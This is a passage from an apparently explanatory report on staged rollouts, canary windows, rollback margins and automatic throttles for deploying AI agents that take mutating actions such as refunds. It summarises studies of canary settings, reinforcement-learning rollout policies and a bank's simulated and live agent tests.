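Sadeghian and colleagues systematically varied the settings of a canary, though they tested retrained prediction models rather than agents. Their data covered subjects such as electricity, weather, airlines and insects. By default, the new model received 20% of cases until 300 of them had labels, then all cases until another 600 had labels. The system rolled back to the old model if the new one's accuracy was more than three percentage points lower.

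The table shows how changing one setting affected the score, which is the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Each retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction. "Unclear" means the average change was within two standard errors of zero.

| Change from the default | Four mixed streams | Two insect streams |
|---|---|---|
| Canary share of 10% | +2,406 | −11,456 |
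| Canary share of 40% | +996, unclear | −10,402 |
| Both windows half as long | +2,229 | +5,232, unclear |
| Both windows twice as long | +2,055 | +5,369, unclear |
| Rollback margin of one point | +853, unclear | +4,548 |
| Rollback margin of five points | +30, unclear | −263, unclear |

No setting was best everywhere. Even among the four mixed streams, the 10% share gained 12,384 points on one and lost 2,945 on another. In ten of the 21 settings the researchers compared in this way, the effect changed direction between the two groups. An operator who copies another team's canary share or window length therefore has little reason to expect the same result.

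Removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary had rejected many retrained models that would have made better predictions. This shows how much false stops can hurt performance, but it is weak evidence against canaries for agents that move money, because the score counted all wrong predictions equally and none of them caused damage that had to be repaired.

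The windows were also far too short to detect rare harm. With 300 labelled cases, the smallest difference in accuracy that the test for promoting a new model could reliably detect was 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on how often the two models disagreed. The bad refund agent differs from the incumbent by only 0.4 points. A routing method made the estimate 2.3 times more precise but didn't improve the score on the electricity data. The researchers attribute this to the short window, which may not represent the thousands of cases that follow.

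### Learning a rollout policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning could in principle find a good rule without anyone writing it. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on ordinary software in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each possible action and updates the estimate after each result. Their program decided when to move an update from 50 internal testers to 1,000 users and then to all 10,000. Delays and downtime reduced the reward.

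The test replayed the times at which engineers had found 136 defects during about 25 hours of testing an older program. On average, the learned policies caused 2.79 times as much downtime as the best fixed policies with the same delivery time. They took 2.72 times as long to deliver as the best fixed policies with the same downtime. The comparison favours the fixed policies because the researchers chose them using the full data, while the learning program received data on each defect only as it occurred.

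The learned policies were competitive when the operator tolerated a lot of downtime but fell behind when it tolerated little. That is a bad sign for agents that can do lasting harm. Pritchard and colleagues suggest that the need to explore may explain the gap. A refund throttle that explored on live traffic would sometimes choose too large a share and harm customers while it learned. Training it in a simulation would avoid this, but the throttle would also learn the simulation's errors. Either way, the operator would need a fixed harm budget that the learned policy couldn't override.

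### Tests on live agents

In December 2026, a brief search of research papers found no test of an automatic throttle on live agents that take mutating actions. The search didn't cover news reports or company websites, and companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

Nubank's work comes closest to testing a throttle. One deployed version of its card-delivery agent could change a customer's registered address, a mutating action. For the agent that replaced it, Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then compared the chosen model with the existing one in a live A/B test. The new model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points. This is good evidence that simulation can help find a better agent. But the A/B test didn't measure whether a rule for changing the agent's share limited harm, and its reported results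 don't include a count of wrong changes to customers' records.

Nobody has yet carried out Lonkar's plan for a study of real agents, but it includes much of what a throttle test would need. The operator fixes the limits and stop rules in advance, records irreversible effects and compensating actions, and reports failures during the canary separately from errors in the offline tests. To test a throttle, the operator would also randomly assign each new candidate to the throttle or to a fixed schedule with the same rate of false stops. The test could begin with store credit and move on to card refunds only if the throttle works.
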